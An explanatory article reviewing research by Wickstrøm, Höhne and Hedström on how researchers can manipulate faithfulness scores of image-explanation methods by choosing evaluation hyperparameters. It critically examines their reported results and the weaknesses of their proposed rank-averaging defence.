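# Anna Hedström and Co-authors on Manipulating the Evaluation of AI Explanations

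## How explanation methods are scored and which choices are left open

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output. Much of it concerns neural networks that classify images. Such a network takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for each class, such as "pneumonia" or "the digit 3", but users can't see from the score alone which part of the image mattered. An explanation method gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. Many such methods exist, and they can give contradictory results for the same image, so researchers need a way to compare them.

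Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that a researcher can easily manipulate the usual comparison by choosing among commonly used test settings, which can shift the scores and sometimes reverse the ranking. Kristoffer Wickstrøm was then at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Marina Höhne at the Leibniz Institute of Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) and the University of Potsdam, and Anna Hedström at TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. They presented the work at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in autumn 2024 and posted a version on the preprint server arXiv that December. A shorter version, *The Price of Freedom*, appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024.

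Hedström mainly studies the evaluation of explanations. In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) described an open-source Python toolkit of evaluation metrics. By the paper's count, it includes 27 metrics, compared with five in three similar libraries combined. They cautioned that results can depend heavily on how the user sets a metric's parameters, which they called "practically well-known but not yet publicly recognised". A companion project, MetaQuantus, tests the metrics themselves. The 2024 paper examines what a researcher with a favourite method could do with this sensitivity to parameters.

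For an image of 784 pixels, an explanation method returns 784 numbers, called attributions, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. The paper tests three methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share according to its contribution, until the whole score is distributed among the pixels. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to electric current, which a circuit divides without losing any. Saliency takes the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. KernelSHAP hides many combinations of features, records the output, and fits a simple linear model to estimate what each feature contributes on average. Because the three methods define importance differently, there is no reason to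 expect them to produce the same heatmap.

An evaluator can score a classifier by counting its errors on labelled test images, but explanations have no such labels. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a ground truth explanation would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was meant to supply. Looking at an explanation heatmap does not show whether it is correct either. If it highlights the branch in a picture of a bird, the model may rely on branches, or the explanation may be wrong.

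Researchers therefore measure properties that a good explanation ought to have. Quantus sorts the metrics into six families:

- Faithfulness: how well the explanation matches what the model actually relies on.
- Robustness: whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly and the output does not.
- Localisation: whether the important pixels fall inside a region of interest, such as a box around the object.
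- Complexity: whether the explanation gets by with few features.
- Randomisation: whether the explanation deteriorates, as it should, when somebody scrambles the model's parameters or the labels.
- Axiomatic metrics: whether the attributions obey formal rules laid down in advance.

There is no standard protocol for scoring explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics, and could merge the metrics into no fewer than 41 groups. Definitions differ even among faithfulness metrics. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) took three published criteria and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One criterion measures whether the selected features suffice for the prediction on their own, and another measures whether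 the prediction gets worse without them. Both are reasonable readings of "faithful". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete, and that an evaluator has to justify the choices that complete it.

### The faithfulness test

Wickstrøm and colleagues concentrate on a test that grew out of mid-2010s work, including *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). If an explanation is right about which pixels matter, erasing those pixels first should quickly ruin the prediction.

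The evaluator sorts all pixels by attribution, highest first, and divides the sorted list into groups of equal size. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so groups of 28 pixels make 28 groups. The evaluator overwrites the top group with some replacement, runs the altered image through the model and records the output. The evaluator then does the same with each subsequent group, keeping the earlier replacements, until the whole image has been overwritten. The faithfulness curve plots the recorded outputs against the number of groups replaced. The evaluator reduces each curve to a single number, often the area under the curve (AUC), and averages over many images. A steep early drop leaves little area under the curve, so a low AUC counts as good.

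An invented example shows the arithmetic. Explanations A and B concern the same prediction, and the evaluator has cut the pixels into four groups.

| Groups replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, explanation A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model output, explanation B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both rows end at 0.1 because by then every pixel has been removed and the order no longer matters. With straight lines between the points and each step one unit wide, the area for A is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55, and the area for B is 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.50. A's smaller area is the better score because the pixels it ranked highest mattered more to the model's prediction than those B ranked highest.

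### Four choices without a correct value

Before scoring an explanation method, the evaluator has to choose values for several hyperparameters. One complete combination of these values is a setting. Without a ground truth explanation, the evaluator has nothing to tune the hyperparameters against. Researchers mostly follow earlier papers, but those papers differ, so an evaluator can cite precedent for a range of settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues discuss four hyperparameters.

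Group size is a compromise. Replacing one pixel at a time would take 784 runs of the model for a single MNIST digit and about 50,000 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Changing one or a few pixels can also have adversarial effects, meaning that the output changes far more than the content of those pixels warrants. Very large groups require few runs but make the curve so coarse that two explanations become hard to tell apart. Some researchers set the group size to the width of the image, 28 or 224 pixels, but this is only a convention.

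Halving the group size also doubles the number of points on the curve, which roughly doubles the area if each step still counts as one unit. Dividing the area by the number of steps would cancel this effect. Wickstrøm and colleagues report MNIST scores above 20 although their example curves run between 0 and 1, so they appear not to have divided, and their raw scores for different group sizes are not comparable.

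The replacement method causes the most difficulty. Literally removing a pixel is impossible, because a standard image network needs a value in every position. Common replacements are zero (black), random noise and a blurred copy of the image. Black can work for ordinary photographs, but it fails on images with a black background, such as MNIST digits. Suppose an explanation correctly picks out the dark gap on the left that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Painting that gap black changes nothing, so the output stays high and the correct explanation receives a bad score. Noise would change the gap, but it adds bright specks that no handwritten digit contains.

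In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show that the choice of filling can change which explanation method scores best, even for a fully transparent linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take a dim pixel with value 0.1 and weight 2, and a bright pixel with value 0.9 and weight 1. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so the bright pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 shifts the output by 1.0 and 0.5 on average, so the dim pixel then matters more. With zero filling, methods that take the pixel's value into account, such as Integrated Gradients, get the best possible scores. With added noise, the best possible scores go to Saliency and its relative SmoothGrad, which use only the weight.

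Picard and colleagues found the same instability when they scored more than 15 methods on a large image network, using over 2,000 photographs. On MNIST, switching the replacement from noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first among the three methods that Wickstrøm and colleagues compared. For this reason, some evaluations now report results under more than one replacement choice, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which uses two.

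The main alternative to AUC for aggregation is a correlation between the model's outputs and the summed attributions of each group, on the reasoning that the output should fall gradually, in step with the importance of the pixels removed. Both are in regular use, and they can disagree. In the invented example, suppose the attributions in the four groups add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1 for both explanations. The correlation is then about 0.91 for A and 0.99 for B. Higher is better for a correlation, so B wins, although A won on AUC with barely a third of B's area. AUC uses only the order of the pixels and is lowest when the output collapses suddenly, while correlation also uses the size of the attributions and is highest when the output declines steadily. It is hard to see why either would be the right notion of faithfulness in general.

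An evaluator who has chosen AUC must still decide how much of the curve to count. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven explanation methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. Over the whole curve, the two leading methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, tied at 0.336. Over the first 30% of steps, Gradient Attention Rollout led, 0.110 to 0.117. The confidence intervals overlap, so the lead may be noise, but a reader who saw only the scores for the first 30% would conclude that Gradient Attention Rollout was better.

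Normalisation, the last of the four, is used because methods produce attributions on very different scales. A simple scheme subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Applied to each image separately, it keeps the pixels in the same order, so by itself it cannot change an AUC that depends only on order. Other schemes can change the AUC by reordering the pixels. For example, LRP may give negative attributions to pixels that are evidence against the predicted class, and these normally come last. If the evaluator takes absolute values first, as a Quantus user can with a single option, strongly negative pixels move towards the front and the test goes through the pixels in a different order. Whether evidence against a class should count as "important" depends on what the user wants to know.

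### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacing pixels also causes a more general problem. A photograph with a third of its pixels overwritten is out-of-distribution, meaning that it resembles nothing in the training data, and the model's output on it may be erratic. A drop in the output may therefore only reflect how strange the image is, and not the loss of important information that the evaluator is trying to detect. The standard procedure makes this worse by continuing until the whole image is replaced, so much of the curve comes from images unlike any in the training data. Stopping early, for instance once the predicted class changes, would help, but as Wickstrøm and colleagues note, the stopping rule then becomes another hyperparameter to choose.

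Picard and colleagues tried to find a filling that avoids the problem. They measured how much class evidence each filling removed and how far the altered images lay from normal ones in the network's internal representation. None of the existing fillings did well on both measures. Those that removed information efficiently also pushed the images furthest out of distribution. For most fillings, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the image consisted only of filling.

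The MRI study illustrates how badly this can obscure a comparison. When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out regions with a value far below any real intensity in the scans, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ordering of the regions scored 0.355, which is nearly the same. When they used attention masking, which makes the network skip the chosen regions, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. White filling produced a gap between these two. The study tested one classifier with 57% accuracy on 116 test cases, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, an evaluator who had tried only black filling could have concluded that none of the methods was much better than chance.

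Localisation metrics are less exposed to manipulation. They compare the heatmap with a marked region and never alter the image, so there is no filling to choose and no out-of-distribution input. Wickstrøm and colleagues count one hyperparameter or none for most localisation metrics, against at least three for faithfulness, which leaves far fewer settings to manipulate. But localisation metrics don't measure whether an explanation reflects what the model used. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate explanation will highlight the water rather than the marked boat and score poorly.

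## The two manipulations and what the experiments showed

The switch from noise to blurring that takes LRP from last place to first on MNIST produces these scores, with groups of 28 pixels in both rows. Lower is better:

| Replacement | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blurring | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

Wickstrøm and colleagues open their paper with this example. Both replacements are common in published work, so without inventing any numbers, a researcher who prefers Saliency could report the first row and one who prefers LRP could report the second.

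### Manipulation as a search problem

Wickstrøm and colleagues write an evaluation as a function F(f, x, e, a, b, c) that returns a score. The model f, the image x and the explanation e are given, but the evaluator has to choose the hyperparameters a, b and c, such as the group size, the replacement and the normalisation.

The idea comes from adversarial attacks, in which an attacker changes an image slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Here the attacker changes only the hyperparameters and leaves the model, the image and the explanations untouched. The attacker must choose the hyperparameters from a feasible set of values that a researcher could defend by pointing to common practice.

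Definition 1, intra-manipulation, concerns a single explanation method. With A as the feasible set for the hyperparameter a, the manipulator solves:

maximise F(f, x, e, a, b, c) over a, subject to a ∈ A

The manipulator looks for the acceptable value of a that gives this one method its best score. The search can cover b and c as well. The manipulator can try every option in a small feasible set and use standard optimisation techniques for a large one.

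Definition 2, inter-manipulation, concerns a comparison of several methods. The manipulator wants to favour a target method m, whose explanation is eₘ, over its rivals, whose explanations are eₖ:

maximise F(f, x, eₘ, a, b, c) − Σ F(f, x, eₖ, a, b, c) over a, subject to a ∈ A, where the sum runs over all k ≠ m

All the methods are scored under the same setting, so the comparison looks fair. The chosen setting may improve the target's score, worsen the rivals' scores, or both.

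Inter-manipulation is more worrying than intra-manipulation, since papers usually present a table of methods scored under one setting. Intra-manipulation would matter if a developer tuned the setting for a new method but copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

### The experimental design

The experiments use four image collections. Three have images of 28 × 28 pixels: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing) and PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays). Their classifier is LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s. The fourth is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the 18-layer network ResNet18 as the classifier. Wickstrøm and colleagues scored the explanations on 1,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, 500 from PneumoniaMNIST and 100 from ImageNet, where the larger images make the test slower.

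They kept AUC as the aggregation throughout and varied the other three hyperparameters:

- Group size: 14, 28 or 56 pixels for the small images, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet.
- Replacement: noise from a normal distribution, noise from a uniform distribution, or Gaussian blurring.
- Normalisation: on or off.

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 settings per dataset. The base setting uses the middle group size, uniform noise and no normalisation, and represents an ordinary choice based on the literature.

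Eighteen settings are few enough to try them all, which takes 588 runs of a very small network for one MNIST image and one explanation method. They may amount to only nine distinct tests, because a normalisation that keeps the pixels in the same order can't affect the AUC. The set also leaves out choices that researchers make. None of the 18 settings matches the defaults that the Quantus documentation gives for its version of this test, which are one pixel per step, black replacement and normalisation on, although black would be a poor choice for MNIST.

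### Improving the score of one method

Intra-manipulation lowered every score by at least 66%. Each cell gives the score under the base setting and then the best score that the search found:

| Dataset | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.20 → 7.86 | 20.23 → 6.80 | 23.94 → 8.01 |
| FashionMNIST | 21.46 → 5.37 | 15.65 → 4.72 | 18.28 → 4.81 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 21.31 → 6.06 | 23.28 → 4.23 | 22.06 → 4.29 |
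| ImageNet | 129.61 → 41.48 | 124.93 → 37.53 | 128.72 → 40.14 |

The paper reports improvements of up to 130%. This figure can't be a plain reduction, since a positive score that fell by more than 100% would be negative. The largest reduction in the table is 82%, for Saliency on PneumoniaMNIST.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the group size alone, since the raw areas appear to grow with the number of steps.

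For LRP on MNIST, groups of 28 pixels give a curve with 28 points and 27 intervals, so the base score of 25.20 corresponds to an average height of 25.20/27 = 0.93. The paper's result tables don't list the settings the search chose. If it chose groups of 56 pixels, the curve would have 13 intervals, and the manipulated score of 7.86 would correspond to an average height of 7.86/13 = 0.60. The average height would then have fallen by about 35%, compared with 69% for the raw score.

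This is an inference, but other numbers in the paper support it. In two of the MNIST results in the next table, LRP scores 51.41 and 12.07, roughly double and half its base score. Dividing these by 55 intervals (groups of 14) and 13 intervals (groups of 56) gives 0.93 both times, the same as under the base setting. The scores for Saliency and KernelSHAP agree almost as closely. Both results therefore appear to use the base setting with a different group size. Doubling the group size would then account for LRP's fall from 25.20 to about 12, and only the remaining fall to 7.86 would need another explanation, such as a different replacement.

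So intra-manipulation has a real effect, but it is smaller than it appears in the raw scores. With the same correction, the reductions across the twelve cases range from about 30% to 62%.

### Changing the comparison between methods

The group-size artefact can't change the order of the methods in inter-manipulation, because all three are scored with the same number of steps. It can still inflate or shrink the gaps between them. The table gives the scores under the base setting and under the setting chosen for each target:

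| Dataset | Target | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none (base) | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 | Saliency |
| | LRP | 37.79 | 46.23 | 50.77 | LRP |
| | Saliency | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 | Saliency |
| | KernelSHAP | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | none (base) | 21.46 | 15.65 | 18.28 | Saliency |
| | LRP | 35.42 | 34.75 | 41.42 | Saliency |
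| | Saliency | 43.80 | 31.83 | 37.36 | Saliency |
| | KernelSHAP | 43.80 | 31.83 | 37.36 | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | none (base) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| | LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| | Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Saliency |
| | KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | none (base) | 129.61 | 124.93 | 128.72 | Saliency |
| | LRP | 128.02 | 123.93 | 131.97 | Saliency |
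| | Saliency | 167.14 | 147.56 | 167.74 | Saliency |
| | KernelSHAP | 74.93 | 74.21 | 74.66 | Saliency |

The paper gives two base scores for KernelSHAP on FashionMNIST, 18.28 in the intra-manipulation results and 21.45 in the inter-manipulation results, and Saliency ranks first with either one. The table above uses 18.28 because only that score fits the doubling pattern (twice 18.28 is 36.56, close to the 37.36 in the rows below it).

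In four of the twelve cases, the target method already ranked first under the base setting. Three of the other eight attempts moved the target into first place: LRP on MNIST, and Saliency and KernelSHAP on PneumoniaMNIST.

The clearest success is on MNIST, where LRP goes from last place to first, leading Saliency by more than 8 points, although its own score gets worse, from 25.19 to 37.79. The scores are close to double those for blurring in the opening example, so the search probably chose blurring with groups of 14 pixels. A reader who sees only the finished table has no base score to compare with LRP's, and LRP looks like the clear winner.

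On PneumoniaMNIST the winning margins are only about 0.4 points, or 2% of the score. The settings chosen for Saliency and KernelSHAP also give nearly the same results, with no method's score differing by more than 0.6, so whether Saliency or KernelSHAP comes first may be a matter of chance. LRP's drop is much harder to attribute to chance, since it is first under the base setting and about 6 points behind both rivals under either of the other two.

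The five failures vary in degree. On FashionMNIST, the setting chosen for LRP moves it from last place to second and cuts its gap to Saliency from 5.81 to 0.67, which a paper could describe as a near tie. The settings chosen for KernelSHAP on MNIST and FashionMNIST barely help it, and appear to differ from the base setting only in group size.

On ImageNet, Saliency stays first throughout. Its lead over the runner-up is 3.79 under the base setting, and the manipulator can widen it to 19.58 or shrink it to 0.45. The number of steps explains only some of this change, because the lead also varies as a share of Saliency's own score, from 3% under the base setting to 13% at its widest and 0.6% at its narrowest. A manipulator could therefore use the same experiment to claim either that Saliency is clearly better or that the choice of method hardly matters.

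### What the search was looking for

Definition 2 does not quite describe how Wickstrøm and colleagues seem to have chosen these settings. In both definitions the manipulator maximises a formula, which makes sense when a high score is good. With AUC a low score is good, so maximising the printed formula would make the target look worse. Reversing the sign would fix this, so that the manipulator maximises the rivals' combined score minus the target's score.

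That version doesn't fit every result either. For KernelSHAP on MNIST, the reported choice gives 12.07 + 9.72 − 11.53 = 10.26, while the base setting gives 25.19 + 20.23 − 23.94 = 21.48. A search using this formula would have selected the base setting. The formula adds the scores of two rivals and subtracts only the target's, so raising all three scores equally raises the total, and the search would tend to select settings under which every method does badly.

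A different formula does fit the reported settings. It subtracts the target's score from each rival's score and adds the two differences. In all twelve cases, the reported setting has a larger sum than any other setting for which the paper prints scores on that dataset. For KernelSHAP on MNIST, for example, the sum is −1.27 under the reported setting and −2.46 under the base setting. The paper doesn't state this formula, so it is an inference from the numbers.

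If it is right, it explains why some manipulations changed only the group size. Smaller groups mean more steps, which widen all the gaps. The search tends to select small groups when the sum is positive, because wider gaps increase it. When the sum is negative, as it is for KernelSHAP on MNIST, the search tends to select large groups, which bring the sum closer to zero without changing the order.

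It also means that the search didn't optimize for first place, because a large lead over one method can offset a deficit against another. On ImageNet, the setting chosen for LRP leaves it 4.09 points behind Saliency but 3.95 ahead of KernelSHAP, for a sum of −0.14. Under the setting chosen for KernelSHAP, LRP is 0.72 behind Saliency and 0.27 behind KernelSHAP, for a sum of −0.99. The search selected the first setting, although the second brings LRP closer to the top score.

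A manipulator who cared only about winning would instead maximise the target's lead over its best rival. The paper does not report such a search, so three successes out of eight may understate what somebody could do with the same 18 settings.

### Why the order changes, and how far the result reaches

Wickstrøm and colleagues name two conditions that together make the manipulation possible. First, the scores vary widely across the feasible set, while the three methods' average scores are often close. Second, the same change affects each method's score differently. A change that moved every score by the same amount would not change their ranking. In the opening example, switching from noise to blurring lowers LRP's score by 5.88 and raises Saliency's by 2.73 and KernelSHAP's by 0.93.

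They don't explain why LRP in particular gains from blurring on MNIST. One possible reason is that blurring hardly alters the black background far from the digit, so it mostly changes pixels on and around the strokes. LRP takes a pixel's brightness into account, so it may concentrate on the strokes, whereas Saliency can also give high importance to black pixels that would matter if they were brighter. Random noise brightens those pixels. This explanation would agree with what Picard and colleagues found for a linear model, but nobody has tested it on these networks. Noise isn't always bad for LRP, though, since LRP ranks first with uniform noise on PneumoniaMNIST.

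The experiments cover one family of metrics with one kind of aggregation, three explanation methods and two image networks that are small by current standards. Wickstrøm and colleagues leave robustness and randomisation metrics to future work. The inter-manipulation results also have no error bars, which matters little for LRP's 8-point lead on MNIST but a great deal for the margins of 0.4 on PneumoniaMNIST and for the ImageNet results, which use only 100 photographs.

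Earlier work suggests that the sensitivity is not limited to this selection. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) scored nine explanation methods and three dummy methods, one of them a purely random heatmap, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two larger networks. They tried black, white and two kinds of random replacement and found that the choice significantly affected the faithfulness scores. They also found that no two faithfulness metrics produced rankings that agreed significantly on every network and dataset they tried. A manipulator who could also choose the metric would therefore have more options than the 18 settings provide. But Stassin and colleagues did not search for settings that favour a particular method, so it remains unknown how often such a search would succeed with more methods or larger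 networks.

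## Averaging ranks over all settings as a defence

Both manipulations rely on reporting one setting and keeping quiet about the rest. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore propose a summary of all the settings, which they call Mean Resilience Rank (MRR). The evaluator scores every explanation method under every setting in the feasible set. Within each setting, the evaluator ranks the methods from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, where M is the number of methods. A method's MRR is its average rank divided by M:

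MRR(m) = (1/|A|) Σ R(m, a)/M, where the sum runs over all settings a ∈ A

Here R(m, a) is the rank of method m under setting a, and |A| is the number of settings. A low AUC is good, so a low MRR is good too. With a correlation, high values of both the score and the MRR would be good, so an evaluator who wanted to include AUC and a correlation in one feasible set would have to reverse one of them first.

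The reason for averaging is that nobody can say which setting is correct, but a good method should do well across all of them. If a method keeps ranking near the top, its position probably depends little on any one setting.

The four PneumoniaMNIST comparisons in the previous section can serve as a small feasible set:

| Setting | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 2 | 1 |
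| Chosen for LRP | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen for Saliency | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chosen for KernelSHAP | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Total / (4 × 3) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

KernelSHAP leads although it wins only one of the four comparisons, because it never comes last.

Ranks have a clear advantage over an average of the raw scores, because settings with small groups produce larger areas and would dominate that average. But ranking discards the margins, so a near tie and a lead of almost 20 points both contribute the ranks 0, 1 and 2. MRR has no rule for near ties. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a critique of how machine-learning researchers compare models, describes a variant with such a rule, which sorts accuracies into buckets 1% wide and gives every method in a bucket the same rank.

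### Results and claims

Over all 18 settings, the paper reports these values, with standard deviations:

| Dataset | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.37 ± 0.33 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 ± 0.00 | 0.44 ± 0.31 | 0.22 ± 0.31 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.37 ± 0.31 | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 ± 0.00 | 0.41 ± 0.33 | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| All | 0.29 ± 0.14 | 0.41 ± 0.30 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |

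KernelSHAP leads on FashionMNIST and LRP on the other three datasets. Overall, LRP is ahead of KernelSHAP by 0.02. One place in a ranking of three is worth 0.33, so this lead amounts to roughly four places in total over 72 rankings (18 settings on each of four datasets). It is far too small compared with the spreads to show that LRP is better. Saliency trails by about 0.1, which is still only a third of a place on average.

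In the paper, Wickstrøm and colleagues write that MRR leaves "little room for manipulation", since a leading method has to perform well under many settings and on several datasets. On their conference poster, they make the stronger claim that "Ranking removes the possibility for manipulation", two lines above a remark that the rankings vary a lot. In the abstract of *The Price of Freedom*, they say only that ranking "enhances robustness".

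The poster's claim would be true if somebody else had fixed the feasible set and the list of methods before the researcher saw any results, because the researcher would then have nothing left to choose. In an ordinary paper, though, the researchers choose both. Wickstrøm and colleagues don't report any attempt to manipulate MRR itself, so even the weaker claim is supported only by argument.

### Entries that do not fit the formula

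The caption of the results table gives 0 as the best value and 1 as the worst. With three methods the highest rank is 2, so the worst possible value is 2/3, or 0.67. Saliency's 0.41 is therefore more than halfway from best to worst, although it would be in the better half on the caption's scale. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M would make 1 the worst value, but then the three values for each dataset would add up to 1.5 rather than 1.

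Under the printed formula, the values for each dataset must add up to 1 if there are no ties, because the ranks in every setting are 0, 1 and 2, which sum to 3. The values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and ImageNet add up to 1 within rounding, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

The LRP results have further problems. A spread of zero means that LRP held the same rank under every setting, which can only give 0, 0.33 or 0.67. The table's values of 0.21 for PneumoniaMNIST and 0.26 for ImageNet, both with zero spread, are therefore impossible. The 0.33 with zero spread on FashionMNIST is possible, but it would mean that LRP came second under all 18 settings, and the paper's base scores put LRP last on that dataset.

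LRP's overall value is also odd. The overall value for Saliency and KernelSHAP is the mean of the four dataset values. For LRP that mean is 0.255, but the table lists 0.29. The discrepancy is bigger than LRP's lead over KernelSHAP, although correcting it would widen the lead.

Saliency's results are surprising but not impossible. It has the lowest score in every comparison the paper prints for FashionMNIST and ImageNet, yet MRR puts it last on both. The paper prints at most four of the 18 settings for each dataset, so Saliency could have come last overall by doing very badly under the others. If LRP really was second under every setting on FashionMNIST, an MRR of 0.44 means that Saliency came last under 12 settings, none of which the paper prints, and first under the remaining six.

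Wickstrøm and colleagues have published their code, and someone would need to examine and run it to settle these points. Until then, the reported order of the three methods is best treated as provisional. Wickstrøm and colleagues also cite the large spreads as evidence that the order of the methods changes between settings, but the manipulated scores already show this without the MRR table.

### Choosing the settings

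A manipulator who has to report MRR can no longer pick a single setting, but can still choose which settings the feasible set contains. This can change the ranking without changing any score. In the PneumoniaMNIST example, KernelSHAP leads when ranks are averaged over four settings. Dropping the setting chosen for KernelSHAP puts LRP in the lead, with a rank total of 2 against 3 for KernelSHAP and 4 for Saliency. Keeping only the base setting and the one chosen for Saliency leaves all three methods tied on 2.

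Eighteen settings have 262,143 non-empty subsets. Most would look arbitrary in a paper, but a manipulator needs only one that looks reasonable, and can also add settings from outside the original 18.

Near-duplicate settings make this easier, because each setting has equal weight in the average. Two of the three replacements in the paper are random noise, so noise accounts for 12 of the 18 settings and blurring for six. If both kinds of noise favour one method and blurring favours another, noise will usually decide the result. A researcher who wanted the opposite result could swap one kind of noise for a second strength of blurring. The new set would still have three replacements and 18 settings, and it would be about as easy to defend.

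Adding more settings doesn't automatically help. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, discusses the same issue for benchmarks. More tasks would make a ranking more stable if each provided independent evidence, but tasks in one benchmark often share data sources and design choices. *The Benchmark Lottery* gives the example of two image tasks, CLEVR-Count and CLEVR-Dist, that use the same data, which therefore counts twice in the average score.

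Averaging can also combine settings that test different notions of importance, such as zero filling and added noise. The result then depends on how many settings of each kind the evaluator included, and it may favour a compromise method that is best by neither notion. If a setting is unsuitable, as black filling is for MNIST, doing well under it doesn't show that a method is good.

Wickstrøm and colleagues partly recognise this. They concede that choosing the feasible set takes expert knowledge, and that a badly chosen set could make manipulation worse by adding hyperparameters to choose from. They also say the set should depend on how the particular model responds to its inputs. That is sensible, but it rules out the simplest safeguard, a single list of settings for everybody, and gives a manipulator a respectable reason to depart from the list other researchers use.

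### Choosing the competitors

MRR has another weakness that remains even if the settings are beyond dispute. Take two methods, A and B, and three settings. A beats B under two of them and leads. The researcher then adds two more methods, C and D. Both rank below A and B under the two settings that A wins, and between B and A under the one that B wins:

| Setting | Ranks of A and B alone | Ranks after adding C and D |
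|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0, B 1 | A 0, B 1, C 2, D 3 |
| 2 | A 0, B 1 | A 0, B 1, C 2, D 3 |
| 3 | B 0, A 1 | B 0, C 1, D 2, A 3 |
| Total | A 1, B 2 | B 2, A 3, C 5, D 8 |

A's MRR goes from 0.17 to 0.25, and B's from 0.33 to 0.17. B now leads because the newcomers move A down two places under setting 3 and don't move B down under any setting. Yet no score of A or B has changed, and A still beats B under two of the three settings.

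C and D can be weaker versions of B, since these would tend to do well and badly under the same settings as B. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) describe a researcher who presents a new classifier together with some weaker variations of it, which artificially increase the difference in rank between the new classifier and an existing one. A researcher may do this without bad intentions, since including several versions of a new explanation method would normally look thorough.

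In voting theory, this way of adding up ranks is called the Borda count, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Here the settings are the voters and the explanation methods are the candidates. The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of A and B to depend only on how each voter compares A with B. People noticed early on that they could exploit the Borda count, and Borda replied that he had meant it only for honest men.

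Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this effect in real rankings of language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For world history, they ranked 15 models by accuracy, response time and output length, and averaged the three ranks. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus, and Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

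Even a significance test offers no protection if it uses average ranks. Benavoli and colleagues constructed an example in which two classifiers each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so there is no difference between them when they are compared alone. When three other classifiers are added, the mean ranks of the original two become 2 and 3.5, and the difference is significant under the usual test. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts how often each one wins.

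In the example above, a direct comparison would favour A by two settings to one, whatever else the researcher added. Pairwise results are therefore harder to distort by adding competitors, but they may not yield the single ordered list that readers of an evaluation usually want. A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they compared each pair of models by majority vote across three measures of accuracy and efficiency.

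### Cost and comparability

Wickstrøm and colleagues say the most prominent drawback of MRR is the amount of computation it needs. For MNIST, scoring three methods on 1,000 images takes 84,000 runs of the model under the base setting and about 1.76 million under all 18 settings, or 21 times as many. The ratio is the same for ImageNet, where each run takes far more computation. Every further hyperparameter with two options doubles the total if the evaluator recomputes each setting from scratch. This gives even an honest researcher a reason to keep the feasible set small, and in a small set each choice has more influence on the result.

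They also acknowledge that the scores depend on which methods are included and how many, and conclude that MRR values can't be meaningfully compared across tasks. They suggest a shared database of results in response, but don't mention that adding a method can reverse the order of two others. The number of methods alone changes what a value means. An MRR of 0.29 corresponds to an average position just above second place among three methods, and to about fourth place among ten.

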